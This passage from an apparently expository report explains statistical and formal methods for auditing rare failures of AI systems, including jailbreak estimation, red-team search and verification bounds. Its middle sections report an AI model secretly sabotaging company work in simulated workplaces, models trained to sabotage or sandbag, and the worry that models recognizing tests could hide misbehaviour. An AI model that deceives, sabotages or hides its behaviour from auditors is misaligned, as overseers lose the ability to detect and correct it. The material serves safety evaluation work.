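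*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled examples to learn a score for how close a case is to known failures. An encoder, which may be an existing model, turns each case into a list of numbers, and a formula computes the score from them. At each step, the program keeps roughly the top-scoring tenth of cases and generates new ones in that region. When the score doesn't match the true definition of failure, the program multiplies the estimated failure rate by precision divided by recall. Precision is the share of high-scoring cases that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that get a high score.

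On misread handwritten digits, the average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with a tuned version of traditional subset simulation. Wang and colleagues then estimated how often jailbreaks would succeed in a population of mostly ordinary users, scoring cases with the activations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, an open safety judge. With at least 1 attacker per 1,000 users, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6 percent on average. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28 percent, so the method's real error could be much larger. Recall is also estimated from labelled failures, so the correction omits any kind of failure that is missing from the labels.

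### Which methods an outside auditor can use

| Method | Access or data needed | Rarest cases tested | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over prompts (Wu and Hilton) | Weights, and the exact probability of each prompt | 1 in a billion, in models with up to four layers | Best in 2024, but often zero in the 2026 re-evaluation |
| Gumbel forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or many replies per prompt | Worst of 90,000 prompts | Average error of a factor of 50 |
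| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Weights | About 1 in a billion | About 950 times cheaper for rare single words |
| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Activations for the best version | About 1 in 100,000 | About twice as efficient |
| SCARCE (Wang and colleagues) | Labelled failures and a judge's activations | Jailbreaks with 1 attacker per 1,000 users | Average error of 2.6 percent against uncertain references |

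The largest savings require the model's weights, which outside auditors often don't get. An auditor who has only token probabilities could in principle use a different model as the proposal, if both models divide text into the same tokens and the developer's system can score text it didn't generate. But the importance weights would probably be very uneven, because two separately trained models assign different probabilities to many tokens.

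Black-box access is enough for the insulin example, because the auditor knows the program that generates the conversations and can calculate p(x)/q(x) exactly. An auditor who samples from a log of real conversations can do something similar by picking insulin conversations at a known, higher rate. The auditor usually can't calculate p(x) for prompts written by an automated attacker, because nobody knows how likely real users are to type them. Eshra and colleagues' warning that such attackers drift towards prompts that work still applies, because importance weights can correct for the drift only when both probabilities are known.

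Liu and colleagues suggest that the version of Weighted Ensemble that uses only a harmfulness score would also work with black-box access. The auditor would still need a service that can pause a reply partway through and continue several copies of it. On Llama-3.1-8B, this version performed about as well as the proposal-based methods, but the failure rates were between 0.25 and 4 percent, which ordinary sampling can measure easily.

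### Why the estimates are not upper bounds

An importance sampling estimate supports a lower bound on the failure rate. The estimate is never negative, and its average is either the true rate or, if the proposal excludes some failures, lower. The chance that it is 20 or more times the true rate is therefore at most 5 percent, so an estimate of 1 in a million gives a lower bound of 1 in 20 million with 95 percent confidence. When all the weights are equal, as in the insulin example, the exact binomial method gives a much tighter lower bound of about 0.84 in a million. Both bounds hold even if the proposal misses some routes to failure, since those routes can only make the true rate higher.

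Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same kind for SCARCE. If no step overestimates its own probability on average, the estimate is unlikely ever to rise far above the true value. They call this an "upper envelope", but it doesn't give an auditor an upper bound on the true value, which could still be far above the estimate.

Such a limit has to cover the failures that the proposal misses. One way to get it is to take half of the 100,000 draws from the ordinary input distribution. If those 50,000 conversations contain no failure, the failure rate is at most about 60 in a million at 95 percent confidence. This upper bound is valid but comes entirely from ordinary sampling.

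Diagnostics computed from the sample can also miss a large error. A common one is the effective sample size, which falls when a few large weights dominate the estimate. In the insulin example, all 100 failures have the same weight, so the diagnostic looks perfect even though the estimate is six times too low. Yang and colleagues warn that one cannot certify from the observed weights that the proposal covers unobserved failures. Parulekar and Liu likewise describe their method as risk estimation, not safety certification.

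### Checks that an auditor can demand

An estimate with no guarantee can still be useful if the method has a good record on similar problems. The auditor can establish that record with a known-answer test, which runs the method on rare events whose true rates are already known. The word events that Yang and colleagues used are convenient because the auditor can calculate their rates from ordinary replies. For each reply, the auditor adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the word at each step before it appeared. The average total equals the word's true rate, even if the word never appears in the sample. For the rarest GPT-2 events, with rates near 1 in a billion, this calculation gave the true rate to within about 1 percent.

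The auditor can then choose 59 such events at random and withhold the true rates from whoever runs the estimator. If none of the estimates is more than ten times too low, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that such errors affect fewer than 5 percent of events of that kind. The auditor could then reasonably report ten times the estimate as a cautious figure for dangerous dosage advice, but not as an upper bound, because dangerous advice can take many more forms than a single word. A harder test would count any of several unrelated words as a failure and tell the people building the proposal about only some of them.

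The builders must finalize the estimator's settings before the test and must not fit its outputs to the true rates the way Wu and Hilton did. For a Gumbel forecast, the auditor can hold back most of the prompts, forecast their worst case from the rest, and repeat with different splits. The spread of the errors would provide the error bars the method lacks.

The auditor can look for missed routes by asking two teams to build proposals separately, then calculating how likely each team's failures are under the other's proposal. If the second team had started from warfarin, its failures would have a probability of zero under the insulin proposal, and the omission would be obvious. The auditor could then draw from both proposals and get an estimate close to 6 in a million. Agreement between the teams is weaker evidence, because both may have missed the same route, especially if they used the same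 harmfulness score or labelled examples. Failures found through user complaints or a deliberate search are therefore also worth checking against both proposals.

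## Searching for the worst input

An auditor can refute Claim B, that no user-written prompt produces dangerous dosage advice with probability above 1 percent, by finding one prompt that exceeds that rate. Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is a search for such prompts by people, another model or both. An audit describes the attacker by access to the model, skill, and a budget of queries and time.

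A failure found by searching gives a lower bound on how bad the worst case is, but a search that finds nothing gives no upper bound, because the model may be safe or the attacker may be weak. Finding nothing is evidence of safety only if the auditor knows how often the attacker finds bad prompts that do exist.

The number of tries can matter about as much as the quality of the attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a prompt with a 1 percent chance of eliciting a harmful reply will produce at least one in 392 tries 98 percent of the time. They were criticizing a comparison by Huang and colleagues, in which one attack succeeded on 89 percent of harmful requests, based on the best of 392 replies to each, and another succeeded on 31 percent, based on a single reply to each. Chouldechova's team also sent 160 unaltered requests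 to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, 50 times each. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Another team had reported 88 percent for the best of 17 attack methods with a similar number of tries, although the two teams used different judges.

### Testing the best prompt again

A search for Claim B could go as follows:

1. The auditor records the attacker's access, skill and budget (here black-box access, 1 million queries and 30 days), and the number of fresh replies that will decide the result.
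2. The attacker searches and logs every prompt and reply, including the harmless ones.
3. The auditor picks the prompt that looks most dangerous and fixes its wording.
4. The assistant answers that prompt 2,000 more times in new conversations. Pharmacists judge these replies, and only these count towards the lower bound.

The last step is necessary because a search tends to pick out prompts that scored badly by chance. Suppose the attacker tries 10,000 prompts 20 times each, and every prompt has a true elicitation probability of 0.5 percent. There is a 74 percent chance that at least one prompt gives three or more dangerous replies out of 20. That prompt's measured rate would be at least 15 percent, 30 times its true rate. In 2,000 fresh replies, it would give about 10 dangerous ones, which is 0.5 percent.

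A search for the worst input also favors inputs whose replies the judge scores wrongly. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some attacks may produce nonsensical replies that automated judges wrongly count as harmful. The pharmacists would catch these mistakes.

Suppose 12 of the 2,000 fresh replies are dangerous, a rate of 0.6 percent. At the 99 percent confidence that Claim B specifies, the exact binomial method gives a lower limit of about 0.27 percent. This is below 1 percent, so the result does not refute the claim. The auditor would need at least 32 dangerous replies to do that. The result does not confirm the claim either, because the 95 percent upper limit of about 0.97 percent applies only to this prompt, and another prompt could be worse.

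An auditor who re-tests ten prompts instead of one needs to test each at 99.9 percent confidence to keep the overall chance of a false refutation below 1 percent.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) followed a similar order with AI agents in simulated workplaces. They searched for scenarios in which agents misbehaved, then fixed each scenario and ran it 20 times per model. In one, set in an AI company, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with the company's work while presenting it as legitimate in 11 of 20 runs. Its rate in this scenario is therefore at least 35 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Ten of the other eleven models never did so, but 20 clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to 14 percent for each of them. The researchers had refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn that a low rate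 for another model may only mean that they did not find the version that would make it misbehave.

### How much a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change an auditor's beliefs. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model's failure rate on a fixed set of test prompts. The rate is p under the elevated-risk hypothesis and rp under the acceptable-risk hypothesis, where r is a fraction. Kaur mostly uses r = 0.5, because the most common claim in safety reports is that a risk has been halved.

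The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability under the elevated-risk hypothesis divided by its probability under the acceptable-risk one. Multiplying the auditor's earlier odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the new odds. For a test of n prompts without a failure, the ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

and for a test with exactly one failure it is

Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ⁻¹

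AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000, a clean result on all 520 has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which would lower an auditor's probability of elevated risk from 50 percent to 44 percent. Exactly one failure has a ratio of 1.54 and would raise the probability from 50 percent to 61 percent.

| Elevated failure rate | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean prompts | Likelihood ratio of one failure in 520 |
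|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can move the odds for a given budget. With a fixed set of prompts, the best result for the developer is a clean one, so the ceiling on evidence of safety is Λ₀ at the largest n the budget allows. With at most 100,000 prompts, no result can halve the odds of elevated risk if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Rescoring or regrouping the replies afterwards cannot raise the ceiling. A stricter judge can help, because it counts more replies as failures and so raises the rate being tested.

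There is also a rate at which a clean result and a single failure carry equal evidence. When failures are rare, a clean result lowers the natural logarithm of the odds by about np(1 − r), and one failure raises it by about ln(1/r) − np(1 − r). The two are equal in size when

p = ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, the threshold is 1.33 in 1,000. One failure is stronger evidence than a clean result below that rate and weaker evidence above it. Kaur presents the greater strength of clean results above the threshold as an answer to critics who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless. At an elevated rate of 1 in 100, a clean result is 1.4 times as strong as a single failure on the logarithmic scale.

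That comparison is less striking than it sounds, because a model that fails once in 100 prompts should fail about five times in 520, so a single failure also points towards the lower rate, as the table's first row shows. Kaur notes that the same is true of any elevated rate above twice the crossing point. The clean result outweighs a single failure that points towards the elevated rate only if that rate is between about 1.33 and 2.67 in 1,000.

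The formula is more useful for planning a test. How much evidence an auditor needs depends on their prior odds and on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean prompts at an elevated rate of 1 in 100, but 92,097 at Claim A's limit of 1 in 10,000. The second figure is about three times the 29,956 clean conversations needed to confirm Claim A by random sampling, because Kaur's calculation uses a stricter standard of evidence and compares the model with one that is only half as bad.

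All these figures assume independent prompts, but test writers often produce many variations on one idea. If the 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur also assumed the failure rates instead of measuring them for particular models. The calculation applies only to the failure rate on the test prompts. Prompts in AdvBench and a similar set were over three times as similar to each other as to real users' queries, although Kaur's sample of real queries came from ordinary use and may not represent what real attackers write.

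### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

Kaur extends the formula from fixed prompts to attackers who adapt to the model's replies. Let q₁ be the chance that a whole search reports a failure if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the chance that it reports one if the model is acceptable. After n independent searches that report nothing, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Suppose a search succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful search then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean replies for the same effect at an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000. If the search instead succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable models, and still 90 percent of unsafe ones, five unsuccessful searches cut the odds by a factor of only 7.6. If it succeeds equally often against both, an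 unsuccessful search does not change the odds. Interpreting a failed attack therefore requires its success rate against acceptable models as well as unsafe ones. Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula, and they do not describe any real attacker.

The exponent n is the number of complete searches. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous reply, has run one trial. The million queries in Claim B's search are also one trial, and a second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework in their own favour by counting each query as a trial.

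For Claim B, a model is unsafe if it has at least one prompt above the 1 percent limit, and acceptable otherwise. The fresh re-test keeps q₀, the chance of flagging an acceptable model, to at most 1 percent, because a prompt within the limit rarely produces 32 or more dangerous replies in 2,000. How much a null result lowers the odds that a model is unsafe therefore depends almost entirely on q₁, the chance that the search finds a bad prompt in an unsafe model. A null result cuts those odds about tenfold if q₁ is 90 percent, but only by a factor of 1.4 if q₁ is 30 percent.

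### Planting defects to measure the search

An auditor can estimate q₁ by planting defects and counting how many the search team finds. For the medical assistant, a separate team could train several copies of release 12, each to give dangerous advice on one narrow kind of dosage question. It would mix these with unaltered copies and give them all, unlabeled, to the search team, which would have the same access and budget as in the real audit. If the search team found all of 29 planted defects, the auditor could be 95 percent confident of a detection rate of at least 90 percent for defects of that kind. The unaltered copies would show how often the search team raises false alarms.

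Researchers have run several blind exercises like this, though most are too small to give a useful detection rate. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. VentureBeat reported that the three teams with access to the model's weights and samples of its training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send queries, did not. A detection rate measured with white-box access may therefore overstate what auditors would find without it.

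In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's own audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts per model, and a human auditor then had two hours to review the results. The auditor identified all five correctly. The agent's summary and average scores were enough to identify only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were hard to spot among thousands of transcripts with milder misbehaviour.

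With three detections out of three, the 95 percent lower confidence limit on the detection rate is only 37 percent. The test was also easy in one respect, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set a harder test, in which one team trained some models to underperform deliberately and others to look suspicious while being harmless. The investigating team at first classified one of five models correctly. It flagged one of the two underperforming models and all three harmless ones, so its flags were no evidence of deliberate underperformance. After gaining permission to train the models, it classified two of five correctly. Taylor and colleagues say that one investigating team and ten models, including those from a practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

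Larger samples are hard to get with human auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that people cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, that their skill varies, and that recruiting enough experts is nearly impossible. An automated investigator can start afresh every time. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and ran an investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 on each model 16 times per set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

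With ordinary chat access, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 percent. If the investigator never gave false alarms, a null result at that detection rate would cut the odds of a defect by a factor of 2.4. But every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the investigator would report a defect in a model that has none.

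### Defects unlike the planted ones

The detection rate in AuditBench depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in 83 to 87 percent of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. On models trained on example conversations, the tool helped much less, and its benefit largely disappeared after stronger training against confessing. An auditor who planted defects only through documents would have greatly overestimated how well the search works.

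Detection also depended on the type of behaviour. With chat access alone, the investigator found the behaviour labelled "Animal Welfare" in 60 of 64 runs and "Defer To Users" in 17 of 64. When it could also read transcripts from an automated testing program, it found "Defer To Users" in 41 runs and "Animal Welfare" in 37. A detection rate therefore applies only to the search procedure and the population of defects used to measure it. Nobody knows how closely the real defects in a product resemble the planted ones, and a model that recognizes tests and hides its behaviour would make the measured rate too optimistic.

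An auditor can check how fast detection falls as defects become less familiar to the search team. Another team could plant kinds of failure that the searchers have never practised on, using a training method they have not seen. If detection drops from 90 percent on familiar defects to 40 percent on unfamiliar ones, the lower figure is the better basis for judging a search that finds nothing, though it still applies only to defects that somebody thought of planting.

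Another approach uses the real failures already found to estimate the chance of finding a new kind. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) divides the number of defects reported exactly once by the total number of reports. If 200 reports from randomly chosen users of the medical assistant include 10 kinds of failure that appear only once, the estimated chance that the next report reveals a new kind is 5 percent. The method doesn't require planted defects or a list of possible defects.

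The estimate requires reports that reflect what users encounter. If an attacker finds one weakness and exploits it 200 times, no defect appears only once in the reports, so the estimate is zero even if the model has many other weaknesses. The estimate is too high on average, but any single estimate can be too low, so it is not an upper bound in the sense an auditor needs, despite the paper's title. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53 percent of samples.

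### A guarantee against named attacks

If the auditor limits the claim to particular attackers, random sampling can give an upper bound. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for image classifiers. It fixes the attack method and how much the attack may change each image (its budget), and lists the settings the attacker may choose, such as the number of steps. The risk at one setting is the share of images that the model classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

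A model is "(α, ζ)-safe" if a test with at most a ζ chance of passing a bad model has declared its risk to be no more than α at every listed setting. Feng and colleagues used α = 10 percent and ζ = 5 percent, with 1,000 images. The test has three steps:

1. Run the attack on all the images at each setting and count the successes.
2. For each setting, calculate a p-value, which limits the chance of so few successes if the true risk is above 10 percent.
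3. Take the largest p-value. Declare the model safe if it is 5 percent or less.

With 1,000 images, a model passes if the attack succeeds on no more than about 80 of them in every setting. The auditor can test many settings without making a false pass more likely. A model is unsafe if its true risk exceeds 10 percent in at least one setting. To pass overall, an unsafe model has to pass in that setting, which happens at most 5 percent of the time.

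Trying every setting can take too long, so PROSAC uses an optimization program to look for the largest p-value. The program may not find it exactly, so the auditor has to use a pass mark stricter than 5 percent to keep the guarantee. How much stricter depends on how smoothly the p-value changes between settings. When there are only a few settings, trying them all is safer.

The guarantee covers only the named attack because the proof depends on testing the setting where the model is weak. The largest p-value in the test does not reflect a weakness that appears only under a different attack, a larger budget or an unlisted setting. In the experiments, white-box attacks did more damage than black-box ones even with smaller budgets, so a pass against a black-box attack would be poor evidence about an attacker who had stolen the weights. The bound is also an average over images, so a certified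 model can still fail on particular images every time. Images it already misclassified do not count towards the risk.

An auditor could use the same design for the medical assistant by naming several automated attackers and drawing 299 dosage questions at random. Each attacker would try to reword every question until its elicitation probability exceeded 1 percent, and the auditor would confirm any success on fresh replies. If none succeeded, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that each attacker succeeds on fewer than 1 percent of such questions. Claim B could still be false, because it also covers prompts that none of the named attackers would try, and ruling out failures on those prompts requires a proof.

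## Proving a bound for every input

To cover inputs that nobody has tried, the auditor has to calculate with whole sets of inputs instead of single ones. The auditor defines a set, such as every photograph that differs from a given one by at most one brightness level per pixel, and computes a limit that the model's output cannot exceed for any input in the set. This often works for small networks, but researchers have proved only narrower results for language models. Some proofs cover every prompt but limit only one exact reply at a time, while others cover many replies but only to one prompt.

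### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and the output

f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Each term is a ReLU, a common type of unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the developer claims that the output never exceeds 1.5. The function is the distance of x from zero, so its true maximum is 1 and the claim holds. A network with millions of units has no such shortcut, and testing values of x one by one would never finish.

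Interval arithmetic tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take. Since x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, the two units each output a value between 0 and 1. Adding the two highest values gives an upper bound of 2, which is valid but too loose to confirm the claim. Both units can equal 1 in this calculation, but that would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

One remedy is to split the inputs at zero. When x is between 0 and 1, the first unit is at most 1 and the second is exactly 0, so the output is at most 1. The same reasoning gives a bound of 1 for the other half, so the bound for the whole range is 1.

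The other remedy replaces each unit with a straight line that lies on or above it. Between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so the first unit is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second is at most (−x + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so the sum of the units is at most 1. The lines give a tighter bound than intervals because they preserve the fact that both units depend on the same x.

Bound propagation applies this idea layer by layer. If a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l) and at least αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. The program substitutes these lines back through the network until the bound on the network's output depends only on the original inputs, then evaluates that bound at the worst input in the set. Every choice of α gives a valid bound (an instance of weak duality), so the program can adjust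 the slopes to tighten it.

Branch-and-bound combines the two remedies. When the bound is too loose, the program splits the problem in two, often according to whether one unit's input is positive or negative, and bounds each part separately. It discards the parts whose bounds meet the limit and keeps splitting the rest, until no parts remain or it finds an input that breaks the limit. If 50 units could have either sign, there may be 2⁵⁰ cases to check, about a million billion.

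If the program runs out of time first, the claim is undecided. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes" because their limits are too loose, but adds that they work well in practice. A bound of 2 for the tiny network is not evidence against the claim of 1.5.

### How large a network the tools can handle

No known method is fast on every network, because a proof can require showing that a logical formula has no solution. Feng and Stiller found this with leaked secrets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark that encodes such formulas as ReLU networks, with one input per variable. The first output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy the formula, and the second is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. The verification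 tool has to prove that no input makes the first output reach 1 and the second equal 0.

Practical networks are often easier to verify than the worst case. In July 2026, 13 tools competed on 3,373 problems in the competition's main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation and branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, came second with 3,108.

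The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The properties concerned small changes to a photograph, affecting anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 numbers in the image. Language models use a different design, the transformer, which is harder to bound because its layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input. The competition's benchmark for image transformers used networks with only 68,000 to 76,000 weights, in two or three layers, and allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range. Llama 4 Maverick, the open model used to test FlashProve, has about five million times as many weights as those transformers.

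Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but the network becomes less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for two networks that classify small photographs, with pixel changes of up to two levels in 255. The narrower network classified 83.5 percent of unaltered images correctly and was proved correct under every permitted change for 66.0 percent. The wider network classified 85.4 percent correctly but was proved correct for only 60.3 percent. Proof attempts exceeded the 1,000-second limit in 6.6 percent of cases on the narrower network and 14.3 percent on the wider one.

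### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomized smoothing works on networks of any size because it treats them as black boxes. The product adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that the result of this vote cannot change within a certain distance of the original input. If the noise on each number in the input follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has a probability of at least p (more than one half) on a noisy copy, that distance is

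R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The formula describes the most easily fooled classifier that gives the winning label to a share p of the noisy copies. Its boundary between the labels is flat and lies at distance R from the input. If an attacker moves the input towards the boundary by less than R, the winning label still gets more than half the votes.

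The guarantee is statistical because p has to be estimated by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the exact binomial method gives a lower bound on p of 99.3 percent, at 99.9 percent confidence. With σ = 0.5 and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, R is then 1.23. Getting the same label on 100,000 copies would raise R only to 1.91.

These distances are small. R limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker who spreads a change of 1.23 evenly over the numbers in a VGG-16 image can alter each by less than one level on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The guarantee also covers only the vote, so it does not apply to a product that runs the classifier once to save money.

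### Limiting one reply under every prompt

A bound that covers only small changes to an input is too narrow for a chat assistant, because an attacker can write an entirely new prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* that earlier work on text covered only a few word substitutions around a given input. Their method, VALID, gives limits that hold for every prompt. It is meant to keep a specialized assistant on its subject, for instance by stopping a health chatbot from helping with tax fraud.

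VALID adds a second, much smaller model, the guide, which the developer trains only on text about the permitted subject. The guide never receives the user's prompt. The system answers as follows:

1. The main model writes a reply y to the prompt x. Its probability of writing exactly that reply is L(y|x), and the guide's probability for the same text is G(y).
2. The system returns the reply if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), where N is the number of tokens in the reply and k is a threshold set by the developer.
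3. Otherwise it discards the reply and tries again, up to T times in all. If no reply passes, it declines to answer.

The bound follows directly from the check. Pick any reply y and any prompt x. If y fails the check, the system never returns it. If y passes, the main model's chance of writing it was at most 2^(kN) × G(y). Either way, the chance of returning y on one try is no higher than that, and T tries can multiply it by at most T. Therefore

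chance of returning y ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so the limit holds for every prompt, including those that no attacker has invented yet.

For a reply of 20 tokens, with k = 5 and one try, 2^(kN) is about 10³⁰. If the text is foreign to the guide, and the guide gives each token a probability of 1 in 1,000, G(y) is 10⁻⁶⁰ and the limit is about 1 in 10³⁰. For ordinary medical text, at 1 in 20 per token, the limit is above 1 and so has no effect. The developer wants this, because the assistant should be free to give medical answers.

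In a medical test, Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the main model and a guide with 184 million weights. With the threshold set so that VALID wrongly rejected 10 percent of good medical replies, 95 percent of the off-topic test replies had a limit below 1 in 10 billion. To get a limit of 1 in 100,000 on every off-topic test reply, VALID had to wrongly reject 15 percent of good replies. The score on a medical benchmark, counting only correct answers that passed the check, fell from 73.4 to 66.7 percent, and at a limit of 1 in 10 billion it was 47.7 percent.

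Each limit covers one exact reply, but a user who wants help with tax fraud would accept any of a vast number of wordings. The chance of getting one of them is at most the sum of their limits, which Emde and colleagues say is intractable to compute. A reply with 34 places where either of two words would work has about 17 billion versions. If the limit for each version is 1 in 10 billion, the limits add up to more than 1.

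The same problem affects their example of setting a limit. They recommend a limit of about 1 in a billion for a service that receives 10 requests per second and whose operator can tolerate one off-topic reply from a test set per year. That limit is right if the test set contains one reply, but with 1,000 replies in the set it permits about 315 off-topic replies a year.

VALID could not support Claim B in any case. Dangerous dosage advice is medical text, so the guide may well give it a high probability. Emde and colleagues expect guides to fail often at distinguishing similar sentences with opposite meanings. The guide also assigns a probability to an answer without using the question. In their example, "Once a year" is a good answer about filing tax reports but terrible advice about showering. "Take 10 units" can likewise be right for one diabetic child and dangerous for another.

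### Following the likely replies to one prompt

BEAVER, the method that Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, introduced, bounds the total probability of all failing replies, but to a single prompt. It treats the possible replies as a tree in which each branch adds one token. The search goes as follows:

1. At the start, the empty reply carries 100 percent of the probability, all of it unresolved.
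2. The program takes the most probable unresolved text. If it is incomplete, one run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token, and the program adds these longer texts to the unresolved ones.
3. If the text is a complete reply, the judge decides whether it is a failure, and the program adds its probability to the safe or the failing total.
4. The program stops when no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when it has used up its budget.

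The failing total is a lower bound on the prompt's elicitation probability. Adding the unresolved probability gives an upper bound. Both bounds hold no matter when the program stops, and neither requires a confidence level. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no method that extends one text at a time can reach the same tolerance with fewer runs of the model.

The paper illustrates the search with an invented model that writes computer commands. The user asks for a list of files, and a reply fails if it contains a forbidden command such as "rm", which deletes files. After eight runs, the program has found three safe replies with a total probability of 58 percent and one failing reply with a probability of 9 percent. The other 33 percent is unresolved, so the elicitation probability is between 9 and 42 percent. If the judge can mark an unfinished reply as failing as soon as a forbidden command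 appears, the lower bound rises to 17 percent and the search takes three fewer runs.

Tests on five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights took about two minutes per prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt risky if its elicitation probability was above 10 percent and safe otherwise. They compared BEAVER with a method that samples replies and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones.

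BEAVER outperformed sampling mainly at proving failure. Across 300 prompts that invited toxic replies from Qwen3-30B-A3B, BEAVER certified 93 as risky, while sampling certified only 4. BEAVER certified 74 as safe, compared with 64 for sampling, and left 133 undecided. The average upper bound on failure was 43.4 percent with BEAVER and 44.8 percent with sampling. An auditor who wants to confirm a claim would gain little from BEAVER here, and Claim B's limit is ten times stricter than the one in this test.

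A useful upper bound is much harder to get for long replies. The replies in these tests had at most 32 tokens. Suppose a dosage answer has 200 tokens and the most likely token at each step never has a probability above 90 percent. After 66 tokens, every path has a probability below 1 in 1,000, the tolerance in the toxicity test. The search would stop before it reached any complete answer, and the upper bound would still be 100 percent.

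Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree for their exact lower bounds, but they look for harmful replies first. They average the model's internal activations separately over 64 harmful replies and 64 harmless ones, and treat the difference between the two averages as a direction that leads towards harm. The program then extends the partial replies that are probable and close to that direction. If the direction is wrong, the lower bound is still valid, though looser.

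On one prompt asking for bomb ingredients, 1,000 tokens of computation gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million on the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would reply harmfully. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful reply and gave an upper bound of 5.2 percent, more than 100,000 times the lower bound. In this work, upper bounds come only from sampling. When Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented the method and gave it the same budget as BEAVER, it certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did and none as safe.

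### From single proofs to a population

An auditor can extend proofs about single inputs to a whole population by choosing the inputs at random. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) does this for classifiers. For each random input, the method records the classifier's confidence in its label and the distance to the nearest input with a different label. A local proof like those the competition tools produce can supply the distance.

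Suppose no sampled input has a confidence of at least κ and a distance below ρ. Their theorem then says that, among all inputs with a confidence of at least κ, the share with a distance below ρ is less than

ε / p_min

p_min is a lower limit on how often such confident inputs occur, and ε is a tolerance that determines the sample size. With ε at 0.1 percent and p_min at 10 percent, the share is below 1 percent. The required sample size does not grow with the number of pixels or the size of the network. By contrast, Blohm and colleagues report that formal proofs of robustness over the whole input space have worked only for networks with at most a few hundred weights.

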